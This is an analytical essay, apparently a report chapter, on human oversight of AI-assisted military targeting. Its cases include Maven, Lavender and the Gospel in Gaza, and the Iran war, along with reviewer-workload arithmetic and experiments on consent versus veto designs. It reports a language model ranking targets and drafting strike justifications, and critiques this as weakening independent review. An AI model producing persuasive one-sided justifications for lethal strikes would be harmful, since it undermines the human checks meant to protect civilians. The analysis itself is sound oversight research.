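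The corps wants to move much faster. According to Probasco, about 20 people using Maven have matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET said that a target pass now takes less than a minute. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 made all of these decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst and an approver both had to review each target, each would have 36 seconds. These times are based on a goal rather than current practice, and they are lower bounds because Probasco does not say that one cell would make every decision.

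Language models have since added a different kind of output. CSIS reports that they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. According to Military Times, Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by strategic importance inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. In a staff study, the legal section forms its own opinion of someone else's proposal. A lawyer who reads Claude's draft is still a human check, but starts from a finished text that argues for the strike and has to come up with the objections alone.

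### American agents and the British Asgard

The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control project is meant to replace a division's separate command programs with shared data and applications. The 4th Infantry Division has tested prototypes in Colorado since 2025, including with live artillery. The project also includes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. An agent handling a request for fire might look up the target, check which batteries have ammunition, check the airspace for friendly aircraft, pick a battery and draft the order.

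An operator who has to agree only to the finished order doesn't see the earlier steps unless she opens them. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole order is right about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). An operator who confirms only that the target is an enemy gun will miss any error in the other four steps. The Army could make the agent stop for agreement at every step, but that would use up much of the time the agent saves. It could also let the operator inspect and change any step before she agrees to the order, so that she can intervene as well as agree.

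Either arrangement needs a record of what the operator did. An internal Army memo that became public in October 2025 warned that an early prototype gave the Army no way to see what its users were doing. Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo outdated. The fault would still be serious in any design that relies on human agreement, because an inspector who cannot tell what the operator opened, or for how long, learns little from her click.

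The British Army's Asgard connects drones and other sensors to weapons through software that uses AI to help find targets. The army tried it in Estonia in May 2025, during a NATO exercise, and it is a forerunner of the Digital Targeting Web. As with Maven, the operator does not see an object that the software fails to flag, unless someone also watches the raw feed. Asgard's weapons include one-way attack drones, which an operator with a working link may be able to divert after launch, an option that artillery lacks.

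Public statements about Asgard have focused on how quickly it can strike, and it is less clear where in the process a person must agree. British policy allows both human agreement and human supervision, so the army could later switch from the first to the second without replacing equipment.

### Plans, supplies and other outputs that staff can correct

Land headquarters also use such software for work other than strikes. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* calls Maven a logistics tool as well as a targeting one, but gives little detail. CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield in ordinary language, receives proposed courses of action and uses the same screen to move parts of the plan forward. The scenario illustrated planned features.

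A wrong output in this kind of work usually has to get past more people, over more time, before it hurts anyone. If a supply program forecasts 20,000 litres of fuel for a battalion that will need 30,000, the G-4 staff may notice before the convoy leaves. If they don't, the battalion will report that it is running low, and a second convoy can make up the difference. This works even if nobody agreed to the first forecast, as long as somebody could see and change it. A ranking of three courses of action is similar, because the staff compares the plans and the commander still has to approve one. However, they can't see a fourth course of action that the software never generated.

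However, the time for correction can run out. A wrong fuel forecast on the morning of an attack may strand the battalion, and a route over a bridge too weak for tanks causes harm once the tanks reach it. Some office work also has irreversible effects. Maven's feature for sharing intelligence with allies sends out releasable products automatically, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. If the software wrongly treats a secret report as releasable, an officer can correct the setting a minute later but cannot undo the disclosure.

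### Lavender and the Gospel

The fullest public account of how people review AI-generated targets comes from Gaza, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of it. The IDF used two tools there after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. Lavender concerns people whom Israel suspects of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

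Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same six accounts, so it adds no new witnesses. A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, used documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous, who could include some of the same officers.

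Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said publicly that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel generated 100 a day. In a press release of 2 November 2023, the IDF said the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

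According to six officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants, and a person's rating could rise because he was in a WhatsApp group with one or changed phones often. People above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said that the system at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians.

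The account of the 20-second review comes from one of them, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. He said he would spend about 20 seconds on each person, review dozens a day, and check only that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. He described himself as "a stamp of approval". After his check, a strike still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths.

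The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They also said that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but that this requirement dropped to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. These accounts give some support to the 20-second figure, but a review that short was probably not the norm for every target throughout the war.

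Even on B.'s account, no strike went ahead unless a human acted. But checking that a target is male gives almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked policemen, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or had been given his old phone. Nearly all the men among them would pass this check. If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women, a perfect check of sex still leaves 80 wrong targets among 980. B. therefore authorised strikes without being able to form much of a view on whether Lavender's output was right.

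The error rate of about 10% comes from the same six officers. They said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas in 90% of cases, after which the army approved its use on a large scale. A sample that size can estimate a rate to within a few percentage points, but the result holds only for the threshold and the definition of a member used at the time, and the officers said both changed. Also, 90% of 37,000 is 33,300 people, while American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000. These figures are consistent only if Lavender, which also covered Islamic Jihad, found practically every member of both groups. It is more likely that the error rate was above 10% when the list was longest.

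More automation came after the approval. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked man entered his family home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. On several occasions the bomb fell when the man was not at home, because nobody had checked again. Two sources said the army had preset a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. This authorised in advance the part of the decision that most needs someone to look at the particular house.

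The IDF rejects this account. In its reply to The Guardian, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, requires human agreement at three points. An analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. The IDF also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

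The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is hard to fully believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions, and the magazine does not report him naming Lavender.

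The IDF and the officers may both be partly right about how careful the reviews were, because the IDF describes a procedure and the officers describe what they did. But the officers say their superiors gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, while the IDF says its rules never allowed that, so they cannot both be right about everything. The officers also disagree about dates. The approval supposedly came about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long reviews took and how many suggestions analysts rejected, but it has not.

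### How software shapes the list before anyone approves it

B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army lowered the threshold for attack. Lavender then began to list civil defence workers and police officers. An analyst who reviews names one at a time may not notice this change, because each name looks much like the last. Whoever lowers the threshold in effect nominates thousands of people at once, but none of the three approvals in the IDF's procedure covers the threshold.

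Ranking can matter as much even if every item on the list is correct. Suppose the detection model in the brigade fires cell finds 60 possible enemy guns, and the battery can attack ten before it has to move. The software ranks them by its confidence in the detection. Guns in open fields are easiest to recognise, so they take the top ten places, while the camouflaged guns that are shelling friendly troops rank around fortieth. The operator correctly confirms that each of the top ten is a real gun and agrees to them all, but the battery then has to move before it can attack the guns that are shelling friendly troops.

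Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Maven ranks weapons, and if it puts the fastest option first, a hurried user may take it without noticing a slower one with a smaller warhead. According to CSIS, Maven can show where civilians are, but the constraints CSIS lists for comparing assets are time, distance and fuel.

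A list can also omit information that readers need to question it. The Post's sources said an Israeli analyst could double-click to see what a prediction was based on, but the daily reports for senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. Commanders cannot be more careful with the machine's suggestions if they can't tell which ones they are. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the Gospel reportedly gives no reasons for its selections, whereas the IDF says analysts examine the basis of each suggestion.

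An approver's screen could show the threshold, when someone last changed it, and a sample of what it removed. In the fires cell, a button to re-sort the guns by which ones had fired in the past hour would have been enough, and the operator would not have had to look at all 60.

### The arithmetic of review

The number of people a headquarters needs for its reviews follows from how fast outputs arrive and how long each one takes:

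$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{outputs per hour} \times \text{minutes per review}}{60}$$

If software nominates 120 targets an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, the staff has 600 minutes of work every hour, enough for ten reviewers. Covering the full day in three shifts takes 30 people. If two people must review each nomination independently, the numbers double to 20 and 60. These are minimums, because nominations arrive in bursts and ten people who are busy every minute cannot clear a backlog.

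Four reviewers cannot spend five minutes on each of 120 nominations an hour. They can spend two minutes on each instead. They can keep to five minutes and review 48 an hour, leaving the other 72 either waiting or going ahead unreviewed, depending on the default. Or someone can raise the confidence threshold until only 48 nominations an hour appear. The last option makes human review appear complete only because it hides the other 72 from the reviewers.

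The formula also applies to the Gaza accounts. One person reviewing 37,000 names would need about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 3,100 hours at five minutes each, or 185,000 hours at five hours each. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the IDF's target centre, which ran around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and only reviewed names, they could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in about 31 hours, or spent five hours on each and finished in about 77 days.

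These soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's targets, and the list kept changing, so the real figures would be worse. Still, the workload alone did not force anyone to cut reviews to 20 seconds. One of the officers said instead that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army was willing to live with the errors. On this account, the army kept the review short because of how little a wrong target mattered to it.

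### A thousand targets in the first day of the Iran war

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This was an air and missile campaign, but it used the same Maven software that Army headquarters use. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but each check could have taken longer if several people worked at the same time or checked some targets before that day.

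Several people can review targets at the same time. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, which requires four reviewers on duty if each review takes five minutes. It requires 21 if each takes half an hour, and about 208 if each takes five hours, the longest time in the Gaza accounts. Central Command, which ran the campaign, could probably have found enough people for any of these.

Much of the checking may also have happened before the war. A military can study and approve targets such as airfields and headquarters months in advance. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replayed a clip in which Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, or about five minutes a target at 12 hours a day. He was promoting his company's product and did not say what the work included, so other people may have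 verified the same targets separately. Early approval is risky because the facts can change before the strike. After the deadly strike on a school in Minab, members of Congress asked whether a human had verified that target.

The count covers only targets that US forces hit, so it omits nominations that analysts rejected, which also took time to review. If analysts rejected half of all nominations, they reviewed 2,000. The count also includes targets that may have had nothing to do with AI. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Maven suggested "hundreds of targets", so many of the others appear to have come from somewhere else.

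The figure does show that US forces could plan and carry out strikes at this rate, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Officials have described the checking only in general terms. A Central Command spokesman said that AI does the initial screening of data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, according to a report carried by the Jewish World Review. The head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Neither statement includes a time per target or a rejection rate, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

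The slower weeks that followed may be better evidence of how review works under pressure than the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. As a campaign uses up the targets that staff prepared in peacetime, they have to find and check new ones during the fighting. In Gaza the IDF turned to the Gospel when its prepared list ran low. If all 340 daily targets were new and each needed five hours of review, Central Command would have needed about 71 reviewers on duty at all times.

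Whether reviewers get that time depends partly on what their commanders reward. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An Israeli officer said of the target room, "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets.'" An analyst working under that pressure adds nothing to the day's total by rejecting a nomination, even for a good reason.

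## What do experiments find when operators must consent, or may only object?

Few experiments have compared the two designs directly. Most put one person in a simulator to supervise several drones, and their results conflict. Some favoured management by consent, one favoured management by exception on several measures, and one found no difference. The experiments differed in how much time operators had, how much else they had to do, and how often the software was wrong. Together, they suggest that the choice of design matters little while operators can keep up and more once they fall behind.

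### Experiments that favoured agreement

Ruff and colleagues published an experiment in 2002 that is often cited in research on controlling several drones. One operator searched for targets using several simulated vehicles, while the experimenters varied the level of automation and the accuracy of its advice. According to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, operators performed clearly better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, adds that they also had better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was happening around them and what was likely to happen next.

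Reynolds also cites a similar experiment from 2004, in which Ruff and other colleagues found that management by exception led to poorer performance and a higher workload. The workload result is surprising, since software that acts by itself should leave the operator less to do. One plausible explanation is that an operator who can only object has to keep checking what the software is about to do and finish each check before the software acts.

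Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a similar disadvantage with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct any warning light or gauge that went out of range, and attack ground targets that appeared about once a minute. In some trials they did everything by hand. In others, the computer found the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot checked both and fired. In a fully automated version, the computer also fired.

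Hancock had expected pilots to fly and monitor best when the computer took over targeting completely. They followed the flight path more accurately with either kind of automation than without it, but they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they had to fire the weapon themselves than when the computer fired it. Full automation replaced the job of firing with another job, because Hancock had told the pilots to keep watching the automated targeting and to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly. He also suggests that being responsible for an action one cannot control is stressful.

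This is weaker evidence against override than it looks. Hancock describes no way for the pilots to stop the computer from firing, so he compared agreement with watching, not with override. He also had the computer pick the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, but under full automation he recorded only the pilots' counts of correct hits. The experiment therefore can't show which arrangement would have led to more wrong attacks.

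### An experiment that favoured the veto

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an MIT experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated attack drones. Nine were officer trainees or serving US Air Force officers. Each person ran two half-hour missions with 19 initial targets. Events forced changes to the plan seven times in the easier mission and 13 times in the harder one.

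The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, each with different software. One group saw the mission schedule as a table and another saw it as a coloured timeline. A third had the timeline plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for delaying some attacks. In these three groups, the operator had to arm and fire at every target. For the fourth group, the software armed and fired by itself, but gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice and a box to cancel the action.

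The group with the veto had the highest average score, left its drones waiting the least, and had the best grasp of the current situation. However, the overall difference in scores between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). In the harder mission, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with the warnings and suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two. In the easier mission, no groups differed significantly.

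The poor result of the group with suggestions is not good evidence against consent. Mitchell and colleagues treat its software as the closest match to Ruff's consent condition, but it made suggestions about the schedule and never proposed an attack for the operator to approve. Its warnings tempted people to keep asking for later deadlines while other drones needed attention. The chance that a request succeeded was

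$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

where $t$ is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead succeeded about 86% of the time, and one made a minute ahead only about 12% of the time. The participants did not know the formula, and many kept asking until the last moment.

The experiment by Mitchell and colleagues does not show that a veto design leads to more strikes on friendly forces, or even to more wrong strikes. They write in their summary that the veto group destroyed more "friendly" targets, but in their results section they define these errors as firing at a target after a message had removed it from the plan. All 12 people together made eight such errors, seven of them in the harder mission. The number did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.878), and the group that worked from the table made the most.

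It doesn't show that a veto is safe either, because the groups were too small. Each person had about five chances to make this error, so each group had about 15. An experiment would need roughly 200 such decisions per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. Mitchell and colleagues still suspect that people in the veto group saw firing as the software's job and became complacent about it.

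Operators with a veto correctly stopped an attack 13 times, but used the cancel box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. A headquarters that judged the override by counting clicks on the cancel box would have missed most of the interventions. The researchers interpret the extra steps as a sign that these operators understood the situation and were not clicking blindly.

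The group's better awareness probably came from having less to do. Across the whole experiment, drones spent most of their waiting time (63% in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one) waiting for operators who had not noticed that they were needed. An override design depends on operators noticing when to step in, so freeing them from routine clicks can help. But the veto group was no better at predicting what would happen next, and it was as slow to answer questions from a simulated commander as the group with the table. Mitchell and colleagues think that the veto group needed extra mental effort to keep up with actions it was not performing.

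### An experiment in which the default made no difference

Reynolds ran the most direct comparison, at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. He recruited 24 students, with eight each training as pilots, training as air traffic controllers, and studying human factors. The students looked at images from simulated drones, in which software had put red boxes around suspected enemy vehicles. The software was right 80% of the time, and the students had to correct its mistakes. They also had to respond to a status light and to intruding aircraft.

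Each student worked under both designs. Under consent, nothing happened to an image until the student accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the software processed the image after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a hold button, which restarted the timer. The students handled 95.5% of images correctly under consent and 95.6% under exception, taking an average of 3.5 and 3.7 seconds per image respectively. Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the designs either, and results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of student. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues later published the same findings in a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (2013).

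The experiment found no difference in accuracy, and given the published variances, a true difference of more than about two percentage points looks unlikely under these conditions. Small experiments can miss real differences, but this one compared each student's own scores across the designs, and those scores varied little.

The two designs gave the same result because the students almost never used the default. No student let the timer run out more than once. The designs also give the same result in the fires-cell example when the operator reviews every nomination. Reynolds's figures support that example's assumption that an operator judges equally well under both designs, at least when she has enough time. Under both, the students raised accuracy from the software's 80% to about 95%.

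Reynolds's participants may have been unusually attentive. Reynolds offered $100 to the best performer, and most of the images were easy to judge. Reynolds reports that an earlier experiment with the same simulator and equally reliable software (Wasson, 2005) found accuracy of 89% under consent and 88% under exception. Wasson's participants took 4.6 seconds per image under consent and 6.0 seconds under exception. Reynolds's thesis attributes the slower times under exception to people letting the timer run out on some images. If so, some images were decided by default, but accuracy was almost the same.

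### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time to object | How the software could be wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Up to 30 seconds | It followed a plan that had become outdated | Points for hitting targets, with penalties for mistakes |
| Reynolds | 15 seconds, extendable | It marked the wrong vehicles (80% reliable) | Images handled correctly, and speed |
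| Hancock | No veto described | It chose the wrong weapon for one target in six | Flying accuracy and responses to warnings |

Time pressure and workload probably explain most of the difference. At 3.7 seconds per image, a student in Reynolds's experiment could have answered four images that arrived at once before the timer ran out. The MIT participants had four drones and a changing plan to manage, and the groups' scores differed only in the harder mission. Whether 15 seconds is enough therefore depends on how much else the operator has to do. The surveyed airline pilots' shift towards management by exception when busy is consistent with this.

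Accurate software favours management by exception, as in the fires-cell arithmetic. The software at MIT only had to carry out a plan, and at most three of the 19 initial targets in a mission were supposed to come off the list. But people also check reliable software less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people missed more of the software's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

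More reliable software can still be worth having. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 nominations and the operator catches eight, so two get through. A better model makes two errors, but the operator has come to trust it and catches neither. The number of wrong attacks is the same, although her review now contributes nothing. If the better model made only one error, there would be one wrong attack instead of two, even though she had stopped checking. A headquarters therefore needs to measure both how accurate the software is and how many errors its operators catch.

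The results also depend on how success is measured. At MIT, the score combined targets hit with penalties for mistakes, and software that fires on time without waiting for anyone earns many points. A commander who penalized wrong strikes more heavily might prefer another design given the same data. Hancock measured how well pilots did their other tasks, which matters more to someone flying an aircraft than to an analyst whose only job is to check targets.

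### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the software raised no alert (errors of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how people come to use the software's answer instead of looking for themselves, and sometimes keep to it despite evidence against it.

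The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Requiring a human to agree would not have helped in that case, because the humans were wrong.

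Aversion to the system leads to missed targets more easily when operators must consent than when they may only object, because a distrustful operator can prevent an attack simply by ignoring the nomination. Automation bias leads to wrong attacks under either design.

Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. If operators judge themselves in the same way, they may blame themselves less for letting a timer run out than for clicking "agree", and so feel less pressure to check under exception. None of the drone experiments tested this, and Reynolds's results suggest that the effect is small when people have time and a reason to be careful. Some of his students said they would not risk marking a friendly vehicle even when they had little doubt.

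### West Point cadets and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment on automation bias in 2024, based on a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Reliance on AI advice followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. People with limited knowledge of AI over-relied on it most, and those who knew more judged it more accurately.

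Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. After answering, the cadet usually received advice and could keep or change the answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

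In the five easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials. The rate was 9.0% among the comparison group, the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, cadets made the error less than half as often as the comparison group (8.3% against 18.2%).

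Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it. Differences in skill may also explain some of it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

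The groups also took the test three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But they attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to wider exposure to AI tools since 2022. Testing a group of American civilian students in 2025 would have separated the effect of West Point from the effects of nationality and the intervening years.

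The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that cadets are no less averse to algorithms than civilians, but cadets probably refuse useful advice less often than this. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The paper's total is 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted it. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the answer would then count as averse. Without such trials, the two groups may differ.

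The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. (The tables give higher overall rates of switching than the text, but in both the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but it did not help them, because the advice was wrong at random under both descriptions. If staff respond to a label saying "extensively tested", someone needs to withdraw that label when the software is used on new terrain or against a new enemy.

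### Ways to make approval less automatic

An obvious remedy is to ask for the human's judgement before showing the machine's. In the fires cell, the operator would see the video without a box or label, say what she thinks the object is, and only then see the software's answer. At five seconds each, these judgements would take ten minutes for 120 nominations. They would also give the commander a record of how often she disagreed with the software, how often she then changed her mind, and whether she or the software turned out to be right.

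Everyone in the West Point test answered before seeing the advice, so the test could measure how often advice changed their answers, but not whether answering first reduces automation bias. Broader evidence is encouraging, including a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. But answering first does not help with objects that the software never shows the operator.

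Explanations are less dependable. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is a reason to be cautious about language models that draft a justification for each strike.

A better display can help people notice problems. Porat and colleagues worked with five experienced military drone operators, who first compared each drone's readings with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. They needed five minutes to check a drone and usually found faults late. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked out-of-range readings. The time per drone fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults in about five seconds. They kept this pace when the number of drones doubled from five to ten. But they became no faster at finding the cause of a fault, which had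 taken 13 minutes on average. The same five people did each version, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

That result matters especially for override because an operator can learn from an alert within seconds that something is wrong with a nomination, but may need much longer to decide whether to stop it. If the timer gives her only enough time to notice the problem, she must risk either stopping a good attack or letting a bad one through. Reynolds's hold button is a simple answer because it lets her temporarily change the default to no action without rejecting the target. It could create a backlog if she uses it often.

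Headquarters should be careful about mixing the two designs. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues in which software first assigned sensor tasks to drones and then planned their routes. Operators did better when both steps had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of what the software would do by itself. If a fires cell requires agreement to the target but lets the choice of battery go ahead on a timer, an operator might wrongly assume that the order is waiting for her approval.

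To keep his pilots watching, Hancock deliberately included an error in each automated trial and asked them to count the correct hits. A headquarters could similarly check whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting known false targets into the list during exercises, with a safeguard to stop any order from reaching a gun. The share of false targets that reviewers reject would be direct evidence of how far their agreement can be trusted. Hancock did not test whether his method improved the pilots' performance, so its value as a remedy is unproven.

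Training is the remedy governments mention most readily. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training being effective, but nobody assigned cadets to it at random. An academy could run a randomized trial fairly cheaply by giving a random half of a class a course on a particular model's errors before the test and the other half the same course afterwards.

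### From the simulator to the headquarters

The experiments that compared the two designs tested one person at a time, whereas in a headquarters each of several people may assume that somebody else has checked. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally managed a given number of unmanned vehicles better than one person did. But one operator did better when tasks were similar or areas overlapped, because a team had to spend time coordinating. They did not study whether a second reviewer catches the first one's mistakes, which is what an army counts on when it requires two approvals.

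Orders can also produce what looks like automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not the operator's psychology. A survey of individuals can't detect this. The officers who described 20-second reviews and sweeping approval of Lavender's lists were describing an institution's choice as much as a mental habit. A cadet who resists bad advice in a classroom might still give in to a commander who wants more targets.

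Mistakes also had much smaller consequences than they would in combat. Participants lost some points or a chance at a small prize, and the targets were drawings, coloured vehicles or simple shapes. Real danger might make people more careful, or fear and fatigue might make them accept whatever the screen shows. The longest missions described here lasted half an hour, so they didn't test how operators behave in the tenth hour of a shift or the third week of a campaign, after they have seen the software be right thousands of times.

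The software was simpler too. It marked vehicles, carried out a schedule or gave a one-line identification, and participants could often check it by looking at the picture. A glance isn't enough to verify a ranked list built from several kinds of intelligence. Reynolds's students needed under four seconds per image because the answer was usually visible. If properly checking one nomination takes five minutes, a 15-second veto window is too short for the review that made his two designs equivalent.

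## Can an operator override a fast system in time?

An operator needs more than time to override a system. The operator in the brigade fires cell has sixty seconds to stop an order to fire on a drainpipe. She needs a sign that something is wrong, such as a shape too thin to be a barrel. She also needs information that does not come from the software that made the mistake, such as the raw video; a second look at the software's label is not enough. She needs the authority to stop the order without asking anyone, and a working connection to the battery. Finally, the action must still be stoppable, which rules out a shell in flight.

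These conditions tend to fail together. A broken data link can cut the operator off from the people she would warn and from the other sensors she would use to see that a warning was needed. A staff short of time is also likely to skip the independent check.

### The time condition

An operator can override a wrong output in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

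where $t_{\text{effect}}$ runs from the appearance of the output to the last moment at which a stop still works. The table applies this to an air-defence crew with a minute to spare and to a supply staff with twelve hours.

| Step | Air defence, clear case | Air defence, ambiguous case | Supply plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 hours |
| Understanding | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 1 hour |
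| Deciding | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Transmitting | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 hours |
| Total | 22 seconds | 72 seconds | 9.5 hours |
| Time until the effect | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 hours |

The times of 10 and 60 seconds for understanding come from *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides that gives this range for checking a possible missile's track and identity. The range is rough, and the other times in the table are assumptions.

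The crew has time to stop a wrong engagement in the clear case but not in the ambiguous one. If eight engagements in ten are clear and two are ambiguous, the average check takes 32 seconds, which is within the window, but the crew is still too late in both ambiguous cases. The software is probably also most likely to be wrong in those cases. A headquarters should therefore compare the window with its slowest checks rather than the average. If the crew also has to call a higher headquarters for permission and the call takes 40 seconds, even the clear case takes 62 seconds.

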